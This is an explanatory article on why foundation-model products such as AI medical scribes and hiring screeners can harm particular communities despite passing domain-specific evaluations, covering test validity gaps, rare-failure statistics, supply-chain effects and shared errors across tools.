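# Harm to communities from products built on foundation models that had passed a domain-specific evaluation

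## How a general model becomes a product, and what a domain evaluation tests

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that it can be adapted to many uses. The best known are large language models, which produce text and drive chatbots such as ChatGPT; others turn speech into text or recognise images. Hospitals, law firms, councils and police forces mostly work with a product, which consists of the model plus instructions, added data, filters, an interface and the setting around it. Before release, the model or the product has often undergone a domain-specific evaluation, which tests it on tasks from its field, such as medicine or law. Products that passed such an evaluation have still harmed people, and sometimes a whole group, such as the speakers of a dialect that the product handles badly.

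*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model". They considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it didn't convey that the models are unfinished. They described foundation models as "unfinished intermediate objects", which have no set purpose until someone adapts them. That may be a different organisation, with a use the developer never foresaw, which makes the models hard to test. The paper proposed measuring each model on a representative set of likely uses and publishing the results, much as suppliers publish data sheets for metals and plastics. An alloy's data sheet gives its strength, but an engineer still has to check a bridge built from it, and a product built on a foundation model likewise needs its own test.

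Companies still divide the work as the Stanford group described, although the models the group had in mind, BERT and GPT-3, are long out of date. People create data, someone curates it into datasets, a developer trains the model, a product maker adapts it, and a deployer (such as a hospital, council or employer) uses the result. Upstream stages are closer to the training, and downstream stages are closer to the people the product affects. Adaptation can include further training, rules that restrict the output, classifiers that catch abusive text, and checks of an answer against documents. Bommasani and colleagues reasoned that even a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if someone downstream took the right precautions. Conversely, a well-behaved model can end up in a harmful product if the maker adds a bad instruction or the deployer uses it for a task that nobody has tried it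 on.

### One product from end to end

An AI scribe is an app that listens to a doctor's visit and drafts the notes. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, such apps may record and transcribe the conversation, summarise the transcript, draft referral letters, suggest clinical codes and fill in the health record. They usually combine a speech recognition model with a large language model that turns the transcript into a note.

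*Berta* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scribe in enough detail to identify each party in the chain. The developer was OpenAI, which trained the speech model Whisper and the language model GPT-4o. Alberta Health Services, the Canadian province's public health system, ran an extended version of Whisper and a copy of GPT-4o that the data company Snowflake supplied inside a private cloud. The product maker was a joint team from the health service and the University of Alberta: four emergency physicians, two machine learning engineers, a project analyst and two supervising professors. The health service was also the deployer. Between November 2024 and July 2025, 198 emergency physicians used the scribe for 22,148 sessions in 105 facilities. They were to review and edit each draft, then copy it by hand into the patient's record. Of these physicians, 42% had customised at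 least one note template, so the product varied somewhat between doctors even within one health service.

Whisper learned from some 680,000 hours of speech, all from people with no connection to an emergency department in Alberta. During a consultation, a relative, guardian or child may speak as well as the patient, and NHS England tells buyers to ask whether a scribe can capture all of them. A patient may be able to refuse the recording but does not choose the product. A brother the patient mentions in passing ends up in the notes without having been in the room, and a clinician who opens the record a year later has only the text to work from.

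Commercial product makers often adapt the model more heavily than the Alberta team did. Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023) describes how the company, which sells a scribe, compared general speech services and found that all of them transcribed drug names and diagnoses badly. Nabla retrained Whisper on 586 hours of French and 740 hours of English audio. On the company's own test, which used short sentences dictated by its employees, the share of medical terms that the engine got wrong fell from 27.2% to 13.4% in French and from 26.7% to 19.6% in English. This domain-specific evaluation was sensible for choosing a speech engine, but an employee's dictation is very different from the speech of a frightened patient in a noisy room.

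By October 2024 the product had added layers. Nabla (2024) reported training on 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio, using a language model to check each fact in the draft note against the transcript and the patient's context, and having professional human scribes review every new version. The fact check guards against notes that depart from the transcript, but gives much less protection when the transcript itself is wrong. Because Nabla does not keep the audio by default, the main safeguard against transcript errors is the doctor's memory of the visit.

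Nabla has also argued, in defence of its speech engine, that "one cannot use Whisper's weaknesses to assess Nabla's performance". Nabla is right, and for the same reason Whisper's strengths do not show that the product performs well. A hospital that sees a good score for the underlying model learns about only one component of the product.

Sometimes the developer and the product maker are the same organisation. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, its own product for hospitals. The same announcement named two scribe companies, Abridge and Ambience, among the firms that build on its models through a paid software connection. When OpenAI sells the finished product, one company knows how it trained the model, what instructions it added and what its tests found, and it can change all of these together. When Ambience sells the product, that knowledge is split between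 two companies, and the hospital knows how its own staff use it. Ambience's founders told MIT News that they had seen "a big gap" between general-purpose models and something robust enough for a clinic, and had started a team to close it. Developers count on product makers to do such work. Google describes its medical speech model MedASR as "intended as a starting point for developers", and says that product makers may need to adapt it for English accents and noisy surroundings, among other things. Whether an app built on MedASR understands a patient with a strong accent may therefore depend on whether a second company adapted the model.

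The hospital also has to do some of the checking. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* (Biro, 2026), written with input from the scribe vendor Suki, divides a scribe's performance into three levels: the models, the interface in which clinicians review the draft, and the surrounding health system. Vendors can test the models before a sale. They can also demonstrate the interface, though few publish evidence on how well clinicians spot errors in it. Performance within the health system can be assessed only in live use, because it depends on room acoustics, the pace of visits and which staff actually correct the notes. In England, the buyer is responsible for much of this checking. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to health service executives, explains that some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest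 codes for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices, and that NHS organisations remain responsible for deploying them safely.

### What a good result supports

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports a particular claim. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks for language models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The rest relied on simplified, representative or invented tasks, which is not necessarily a fault, provided that nobody claims more than those tasks can support.

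Medical language models are most often tested on exam questions. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the hundred most cited papers on these models relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. The most popular, MedQA, takes its multiple-choice questions from the United States licensing exam. A score shows how often the tested version of the model, with the instructions it received, picks the right option on questions of this kind. A pass supports much broader conclusions about a human candidate, because examiners have spent decades studying how people's exam results relate to their later practice, and nobody has done the same for models.

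Alaa and colleagues made a start. They paired each MedQA question with ten notes from a large hospital's records in which a doctor had settled on the same drug or diagnosis, and then computed

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the exam question).

If the exam predicted practice perfectly, α would be 1. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions and 28% of the real cases correctly, with an α of 0.29, so a correct exam answer was almost no help in predicting whether it would get the matching patient right. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, scored 54% and 48%, with an α of 0.56. The matching was crude, as the paper notes, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowers its score. Both models are several generations old. Current models would probably do far better on both the exam and the real cases, but that alone would not make the exam a good predictor of performance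 on real cases.

Evaluations that use scoring rubrics are closer to the actual work. Experts write down what a good answer to each case should contain and must avoid, and graders mark the model's free-text answers against these criteria. HealthBench, the example that OpenAI relies on, uses rubrics written by physicians and covers clinical reasoning, safety, handling of uncertainty and communication. A high score supports the claim that the model's answers met more of the physicians' criteria on these written scenarios than another model's did. OpenAI warns against reading the scores as percentage accuracy. No patient acts on the answers, and the score will not reflect dangers that the rubric's writers did not think of.

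In red teaming, experts try to make a system fail. Physicians led several rounds of it on ChatGPT for Healthcare. Finding a failure proves that it can happen, but a round without failures shows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had, and it does not give a failure rate. The result also depends heavily on who the testers are, since a team without anyone who speaks a given dialect is unlikely to test it. OpenAI reports that more than 260 physicians with experience practicing in 60 countries have reviewed over 600,000 model outputs. This is a large effort, but these counts do not measure how often the product fails.

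A pilot puts the product into real use in a limited place or for a limited time; NHS England allows up to four months for scribes. The conclusions it can support depend on what the organisers record. The Alberta pilot recorded use and cost. Monthly sessions rose from 680 to 5,530, and running costs stayed below $30 per physician per month, compared with $99 to $600 for commercial scribes. These figures are good evidence for Vaid and colleagues' claim that a public health system can build and run its own scribe. They are weak evidence that the notes were right, because busy doctors may well keep using a tool that saves time but occasionally gets a dose wrong. The health service approved an expansion to 850 physicians based on the pilot, and left the formal evaluation of note quality to that later stage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the general problem,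 in which an organisation collects accurate data for one purpose and somebody then reads it as evidence for a different claim.

Randomised trials assign people by chance to use the product or carry on as before, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the product. Of all these methods, they support the strongest claim about cause and effect, but only for the outcome measured, the people who took part and the version used. McKinsey's *Ambient scribing at the crossroads* cites two randomised trials of scribes from December 2025, one of which, by Afshar and colleagues, concerns the well-being of health practitioners, according to its title. A scribe could improve practitioners' well-being and still write worse notes for some patients. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) says evaluators should measure what users can achieve because of the AI,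 including later, when they no longer have it, and report the results separately for each kind of user and setting. Separate reporting matters most for communities, because the average can look fine even when one group does badly.

### Harm to a community

An affected community is a group of people who share a language, condition, place or legal situation and who together bear a product's errors, whether or not they chose to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI scribe makes a serious error, such as recording a wrong dose that could harm the patient, in 2% of notes for most patients but in 12% for the one in twenty with a particular accent. The hospital's overall error rate of 2.5% may look acceptable, but patients with that accent face six times the risk that other patients do.

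Worse service is the plainest form of such harm. Bommasani and colleagues collected examples from before 2021, including speech recognition that worked poorly for speakers of African American English and software that misread clinical notes more often for some racial and insurance groups. NHS England warns that scribes may also work less well for people with regional accents, a second language or a speech disorder. It also asks hospitals to watch for patients who stay away because they object to being recorded. Checking the scribes' notes would not reveal this problem, because there are no notes for patients who stay away.

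Poor service leads to unfair decisions when an institution acts on the output. The Stanford group's example was speech recognition used in job interviews and to transcribe court proceedings, where a misheard speaker may lose a job or a case. False records cause harm more slowly. An error in a medical file can reach the next doctor, an insurer or a tribunal, none of whom heard the original conversation. The person it describes may never learn of it.

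The same error can also turn up in many products at once. Bommasani and colleagues warned that all adapted models inherit the flaws of the model beneath them, and *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote of a single point of failure. A woman whose speech the underlying model mishears could face the same fault in differently branded products at her doctor's surgery, the hospital and the council office. "Inherit" is somewhat too strong, because product makers can remove at least part of a flaw if they know of it and choose to. Nabla's retraining, for example, halved the rate of mistaken medical terms in French. Repairing the underlying model can also improve many products at once. But the people affected can hardly notice a shared fault when they don't know that the products share a model, so the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that product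 makers tell them which foundation model each product uses.

The evidence on how such harm comes about is ordered from the most controlled to the least. It starts with theory, which covers six gaps between test and use and a model of the supply chain as a graph. It then moves to experiments on models, outside tests of released products, and randomised studies with the public, clinicians and patients. Studies of products in public services follow, including measured errors of transcription tools. Case reports and lawsuits come next; they involve real injured people, but it is seldom possible to tell from them how common the injury is. Interviews with developers, deployers and communities help explain why so many problems go unnoticed. The law comes last because who should pay for a harm depends on who could have known of it and prevented it.

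## Why a good test result may not carry over to use

A test can mislead in two broad ways even if the testers make no mistakes. It may measure the wrong thing, which is a failure of construct validity. Or it may measure the right thing, but on people, in places or at a time unlike those in actual use, which researchers call a failure of external validity.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for carrying a safety result over to use. The sample must be large enough to separate a real difference from chance, the test inputs must resemble those in use, and a pass must reflect a general property of the model, beyond success on these particular questions. The same conditions apply to any inference from a sample. A product built on a foundation model can run into further trouble, because the testers may have examined only one part of it, the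 maker may change it later, or somebody may release it despite a bad result. There are six gaps to watch for:

- Measurement gap: the test scored something other than what matters in use. A model passes a licensing exam, and a hospital concludes that it can interpret patients' notes.
- Population gap: the people or cases tested differ from those the product meets. A company tests a speech engine on its employees' dictation and sells it to a stroke clinic.
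- Component gap: someone tested the model, but not the whole product with its users. A hospital sees a score for the speech model and nothing about the notes its doctors sign.
- Version gap: the product or its model changed after the test, as happened with Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders.
- Sample-size gap: the harm is too rare to show up in a test of that size. A mistake in one note out of 20,000 will probably not appear among 500 test notes.
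- Decision gap: the test found the problem and someone released the product anyway. A council learns that a transcription tool mishears one dialect and switches it on for everyone.

### The average depends on who is in it

A product's overall error rate is the sum, over all groups of people, of each group's share multiplied by its error rate:

overall error = Σ (share of group × error rate of group)

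Suppose an AI scribe makes an error in 10% of visits by people with a speech disorder and in 1% of all other visits. If 5% of the speakers in the test have a speech disorder, the test's overall error rate is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%. In a clinic where 60% of patients have one, the rate is 0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 1% = 6.4%. The same product makes errors more than four times as often in the clinic as in the test. If the maker had published the error rate for each group, the clinic could have worked out the 6.4% before buying.

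Even that estimate would be rough. In a test of 1,000 visits, only 50 would involve a speech disorder, so the 10% error rate would be based on five errors. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%, so the clinic's overall rate could be anywhere from about 2.4% to 13.5%. The formula also assumes that each group's error rate is the same in the clinic as in the test. The clinic's rate could easily be higher, for example if its patients have more severe speech disorders than the test volunteers did. Reweighting corrects only for the mix of groups, so a clinic with unusual patients still needs a test on its own patients.

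An average can also hide a problem by combining results that should be examined separately. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics had screened with algorithms based on how applicants played online games. These were not foundation models, but few other datasets follow the same people across many employers. US regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate falls below four fifths of the rate for the most selected group. The company's own researchers had pooled all the applications and found no such shortfall. The independent team also found none when it pooled them. The algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

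US guidelines, however, apply to each job separately. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% fell short of the guidelines for Black applicants, and those positions received more than a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The pooled figure was accurate, but people apply for a particular job. The true extent is uncertain because most applicants did not state their race, but the figures are probably underestimates, according to the study.

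### Failures too rare to see

Suppose testers run 5,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^5000. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events in a trial does not show that a treatment causes none. At a rate of 0.06%, a million conversations would include about 600 failures. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence, and the true number could be zero.

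*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates total failures by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, and assumes that failures are independent. The expected total requires only a stable rate, but dependence changes how the failures are spread. Having 600 failures all fall on one community is a different problem from having them scattered.

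The test is much weaker for a small group. If 250 of the 5,000 trials involved people with a speech disorder, a result with no failures still allows a failure rate of up to 3/250, or 1.2%, among them, which is twenty times the limit for the whole sample.

The test trials also need to be independent. If the testers produced the 5,000 trials by rewording 100 cases, the effective sample may be closer to 100, and the upper limit on the failure rate closer to 3%. Running each question only once can also hide failures, since a model may give a good answer one time and a bad one the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated the same prompts many times and found a failure rate of about 5.5% even at the setting that makes a model's output least random.

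Kaur goes further and calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Take two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p or that it is half of p. After n clean trials, the odds on the worse hypothesis change by a factor of

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

AdvBench, a public safety test, has 520 prompts. With that many clean trials and p = 1%, the odds on the worse hypothesis fall by a factor of nearly 14. With p = 0.1%, they fall only to 0.77 times their starting value, so someone who began at 50% would still give that hypothesis a probability of about 44%. If p is below roughly one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials would not halve the odds.

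This limit applies to fixed questions graded pass or fail, and other methods can do better. In Kaur's illustration, a red team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time learns as much from one unsuccessful attempt as from some 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually gave a safe one. They then extrapolated from the riskiest queries in a small sample to a much larger number. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. However, the method assumes that the test queries resemble those in use, so it can help make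 up for a small sample but not for an unrepresentative one.

### When good parts make a worse product

Suppose an AI scribe works in five steps, from recording a visit to filing the note. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all five are right in 0.98^5 = 90.4% of visits. About one visit in ten would then have an error, which a buyer who sees five scores of 98% may not expect.

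The independence assumption matters little here. In the worst case, the errors never overlap and 5 × 2% = 10% of visits contain one, leaving 90% free of errors. In the best case, they all fall on the same visits and 98% are free of errors. Multiplying the five 98% rates gives 90.4%, which is close to the worst case. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to a care robot with three layers that work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. All three work together at least 77% of the time, however their failures are related, and simple multiplication gives 78.7%.

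The 98% figure is the more doubtful assumption. A summariser that scored 98% on clean transcripts may do much worse on transcripts that contain errors. But a later step can also correct an earlier error, as when a doctor notices a wrong dose in the draft. The real figure could be above or below 90%, and only a test of the whole product would show which.

A system can also be unfair even when each of its parts is fair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses a definition of individual fairness under which people who are similar for the purposes of a task should have similar chances of each outcome. It considers a web page with room for one advertisement, where an employer and a seller of household goods each bid fairly for their own task and the seller wins whenever both bid. As an invented example, suppose the employer bids 80% of the time for each of two equally qualified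 people, while the seller independently bids 50% of the time for the first person and 10% for the second. The first person then has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of seeing the job advertisement and the second a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance, even though neither advertiser treated them unfairly on its own task.

Dwork and Ilvento's second example is about college admissions. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance at each college. In group A, half the students have a 100% chance and half have 50%, so the group averages are equal. After each student applies to two colleges, 93.75% of group B have at least one place, against 87.5% of group A. A check of group averages would now find a disparity, but it may be misleading, because the second application brought the students' individual chances closer together.

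They also show that parts that look unfair on their own can combine into a fair whole. To fix the advertising problem, they propose choosing an advertiser at random for the slot and letting only that advertiser decide whether to use it. This keeps the outcome fair for both tasks but shows fewer advertisements. A product maker therefore can't determine whether a product is fair or unfair just by checking each component separately.

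### The supply chain as a graph

The parts of a real product rarely form a single line. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents a product as a directed graph, in which each point is a model or dataset and arrows run from it to the models or datasets built from it. A model's parents are the points with arrows leading directly into it, and its other ancestors are further back. Alberta's scribe, for example, had Whisper and GPT-4o as parents. Its other ancestors included the data OpenAI used to train those models, which the Alberta team could not inspect.

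One explanation for some of the gaps is that the parts shown in the graph are not modular. Hopkins and colleagues compare the finished model to a blended soup, because different combinations of data and training could produce models that behave the same way. An auditor who has only the finished model may therefore be unable to trace a fault to its source.

A product maker usually knows its direct suppliers but not how those suppliers' own sources relate to each other, so it can miss interactions between them. If the same dataset was used both to train the foundation model and to adapt it, the product may be overconfident on similar cases. Likewise, if the developer trained the model on questions that the product maker later uses as a test, the score will be too high, and the product maker may never find out why.

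Control is also dispersed over several organisations. When a developer updates a foundation model, products built on it may break or behave differently, which creates a version gap that the product maker did not cause. Formally, control is dispersed when no downstream adjustment can restore the product's earlier behaviour. Finally, the graph may contain cycles, as when a model's output ends up on the web and then in its successor's training data.

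Hopkins and colleagues tested two consequences. The first case study concerns a hiring tool whose maker has to explain its decisions but cannot look inside its suppliers' models. They used a common method called LIME, which makes many small changes to an input and fits a straight-line approximation to the effect on the output. Each company explains its own model in this way, and the next company down the line multiplies that explanation by its own, following the chain rule of calculus. They proved that the expected error of the final explanation has an upper bound of the form

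C^(d−1) × (error of the first explanation) + further terms

where d is the number of models in the line and C depends on the models and the quality of each explanation. If C is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and they show that no tighter general bound exists. In simulations with small neural networks, explanations passed along the chain diverged further from those computed with full access as the chain grew longer or each company had more suppliers. A simulated applicant who followed the chain's explanation also had to change more to get a different decision. The data were synthetic and the models tiny, so the simulations give no error rate for any real hiring tool. They do make it doubtful that a chain of companies can meet a duty to explain by each explaining its own part.

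In the second case study, a developer trains a model to satisfy one definition of fairness, and a product maker adapts it to satisfy another. The theoretical result treats adaptation as learning a new set of weights r on top of features that the developer has already fixed:

(εv / εp) × C5 ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ ηv × C6

Here εp measures how far the developer's model departs from the developer's fairness rule, εv how far the adapted model departs from that same rule, and ηv how far the adapted model departs from the product maker's own rule. C5 and C6 depend on the models. If the product maker undoes the developer's choice, εv rises and the weights must be larger, which conflicts with the small weights needed to keep ηv small.

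To test this, the team trained over 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds, with the background of the photograph standing in for a sensitive attribute such as race. The stronger the fairness rule in the first model, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness that the adapted models could reach. The first model's rule had more effect than the one applied during adaptation. Hopkins and colleagues stress that this is not an argument against applying fairness rules to the first model, since a developer who ignores fairness also makes a choice that product makers must accept. Small classifiers of bird photographs are very different from a language model in a hospital, and experiments on whether bias passes from a foundation model to its products have had mixed results. But the case study shows how a product maker can remove an unwanted property and still end up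 with a model that is worse in other ways.

### Effects between the components

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) divide current tests into those that examine a foundation model or a single component and those that treat the finished application as a black box. They argue that both kinds miss the cascade, their word for the way components act on each other's inputs and outputs.

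Their example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier bought from another company flags a mental health crisis, and a language model responds to that crisis, so a moment of stress ends in a formal report. Each component may have worked as its supplier intended, and the message alone would probably not have set off an alarm. *Caught in the Cascade* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, described such intermediate layers as the missing middle of auditing, since a test of the model would show only that it recognises distress and a test of the application would show only the final advice.

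In a stakeholder cascade, the developer, the product maker, the deployer and the users all shape the product's behaviour, but each usually sees only their own contribution. An instruction from one may override a safeguard from another without either knowing.

The chatbot is an invented case, and the paper does not measure how often such cascades cause harm. A test of the whole application with realistic message histories might well catch the false alarm. Neumann and Singh accept that application tests can detect some of these effects, but argue that such tests often cannot show where an effect came from and may not cover the conditions that trigger it. Their argument is therefore stronger on how hard faults are to repair than on how hard they are to detect.

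A product with five components, each with three settings, can have 3^5 = 243 versions, and nobody will test all of them every time one supplier changes something. Neumann and Singh recommend methods that trace data from one component to the next. In the chatbot's case, a log of each component's input and output would at least show that the classifier had classified stress as a crisis. Publishing everything is risky, though, because attackers can use details of safety instructions to get around them.

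### When many organisations use the same model

A test of one product can also miss harm that arises when several products make the same errors. Suppose five employers use five screening tools, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five tools reject the same suitable applicant is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If the tools are copies of one model and receive the same information, the probability is 1 in 10. Testing any one tool gives the same 10% error rate in both cases, because the test covers only one of the five decisions the applicant depends on.

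*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The paper mentions applicants who are rejected by every employer, but its theorem is about the employers. Two firms each hire one person, in random order, using either their own ranking of the candidates or a shared, more accurate one. Under fairly general conditions, both firms will choose the shared ranking, although both would do better if each used its own. This is because the firm that hires second benefits from an independent ranking, while a shared ranking repeats the same mistakes.

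Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned to the people on the receiving end. They defined outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker, and measured it as

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

H is 1 when failures are independent. For the five identical tools it is 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000. In their experiments, models trained on the same data usually failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers adapted from the foundation model CLIP had less homogeneous failures than classifiers trained from scratch, perhaps because CLIP had learned from much broader data. Failures among the adapted models were more homogeneous when the foundation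 model was left unchanged than when it was retrained. Five products built on one model therefore need not behave like five copies, particularly if their makers adapt it heavily.

Products built on different models do not make errors independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong. In a simulation where 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of this agreement is legitimate, because some applicants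 were a poor fit for the job.

Newer results also suggest that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Shared errors can also distort the tests. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, partly because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

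This can happen even when the models share no components, because some people are hard for all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one applicant in twenty has a particular accent, and five unrelated tools each wrongly reject 80% of these applicants and 6.3% of everyone else. Each tool still has an overall error rate of 10%. Even if the tools' errors are otherwise independent, all five reject 0.8^5, or about a third, of the applicants with that accent. That is 1.6% of all applicants, over 1,600 times the one in 100,000 expected if the errors were fully independent. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found some evidence of such shared difficulty. Deployed systems often failed the same people, and in skin diagnosis, dermatologists' errors partly predicted which cases the systems would get wrong.

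In the pymetrics records, decisions about the same applicant were not independent. The algorithms rejected 4% of the people who applied to ten positions from all ten, more than the positions' individual rejection rates would produce by chance. In a simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. The company also stored each person's game results for 330 days and reused them, so one poor result could count against someone for almost a year. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed 83,000 fictitious applications to large US firms and found that rejections were close to independent. But the researchers who wrote those applications had made them about equally attractive, which removes one reason for employers to agree, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of using a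 single vendor.

There is also a serious argument that the worry about shared algorithms is exaggerated. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. The runner-up at one firm may be another's first choice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss of overall welfare in one such hiring market and finds no grave risk. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination and to correct.

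This reply works for jobs because their number is fixed. The number of accurate medical notes is not, since a wrong note for one patient does not free up a correct one for another. The reply also does not cover a service that accepts everyone above a set score, and Hedden and Raghavan agree that different algorithms would let more people through in such a system. Still, independent tools are not always better for the people affected. If five tools each err 10% of the time, the average person suffers half an error whether the tools are independent or identical. Independent tools spread these errors over 41% of people, while identical tools concentrate them on 10%, who each suffer all five. Spreading the errors helps job applicants, who need only one acceptance, but it puts more patients at risk if a single wrong dose can injure them.

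### What a domain test can still rule out

Domain tests are still useful despite these arguments. Every calculation above needs error rates for groups, steps or tools, and those have to come from tests. Even a small or unrepresentative test can find a failure worth fixing. A clean result can also be strong evidence. Kaur calculates that with 520 prompts and a suspected harm rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure would, because seeing no failures at that rate would be surprising. Below a suspected rate of about 0.13%, a failure would be stronger evidence than a clean result. Domain tests are therefore good at ruling out frequent failures, provided that the test cases resemble those in use.

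The arithmetic doesn't help with the decision gap. In the first example, the test found a 10% error rate among people with a speech disorder, but a buyer who saw only the 1.45% average would have had little reason to hesitate. A buyer who saw both figures might still go ahead because the product saves time for everyone else.

A more useful test for an affected community need not be very large. About 300 independent trials from that community, all without a failure, are enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence. Alberta's 22,148 pilot sessions would have included over 400 sessions from a group that made up 2% of patients.

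## Experiments on models

An experiment on a model can change one thing and keep everything else the same. If a researcher gives a model the same care note twice, once about a man and once about a woman, a consistent difference between the outputs must come from how the model handles gender. No council could compare its real clients so cleanly. Such experiments can therefore test whether a good score for the underlying model, or for the model in one field, predicts how it will behave in a particular use, as many buyers assume.

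### Bias before and after adaptation

Researchers first examined this assumption with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The usual measure of their bias was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). To test for gender bias about careers, it computes for each word w

s(w) = average similarity of w to career words − average similarity of w to family words

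and compares the total for male words with the total for female words. Many researchers tried to reduce this bias, assuming that applications built on the embeddings would then be fairer.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias measured in word embeddings predicts bias in the applications that use them. They raised or lowered the bias in English and Spanish embeddings, trained hundreds of models on them, and measured how unevenly the models performed at detecting hate speech and, in English, at working out whom a pronoun refers to. No correlation held across tasks and languages. On the pronoun task, WEAT, a measure of bias in embeddings, correlated moderately with the application's bias for word2vec embeddings but not for fastText. The researchers advised engineers to measure bias in the application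 itself.

Part of the mismatch came from the measures. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns, but still weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) computed a measure that had predicted application bias well on a different dataset, and the relationship disappeared (r² = 0.025). An upstream score therefore seems to predict best when the upstream test closely resembles the product's use, but such a test saves the product maker little work.

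Foundation models added another step, fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data for a particular task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each occupation they computed

share of "she" biographies classified correctly / share of "he" biographies classified correctly

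The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Removing bias from RoBERTa before fine-tuning lowered the upstream measure, but the figure for surgeons stayed at 1.3. Even when the researchers randomised RoBERTa's weights, the pattern of disparities across occupations after fine-tuning hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). The fine-tuning data explained much more of the disparities. Where the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio was 6.5% higher. An upstream change as large as the one debiasing achieved for nurses moved the ratio by only 0.5%.

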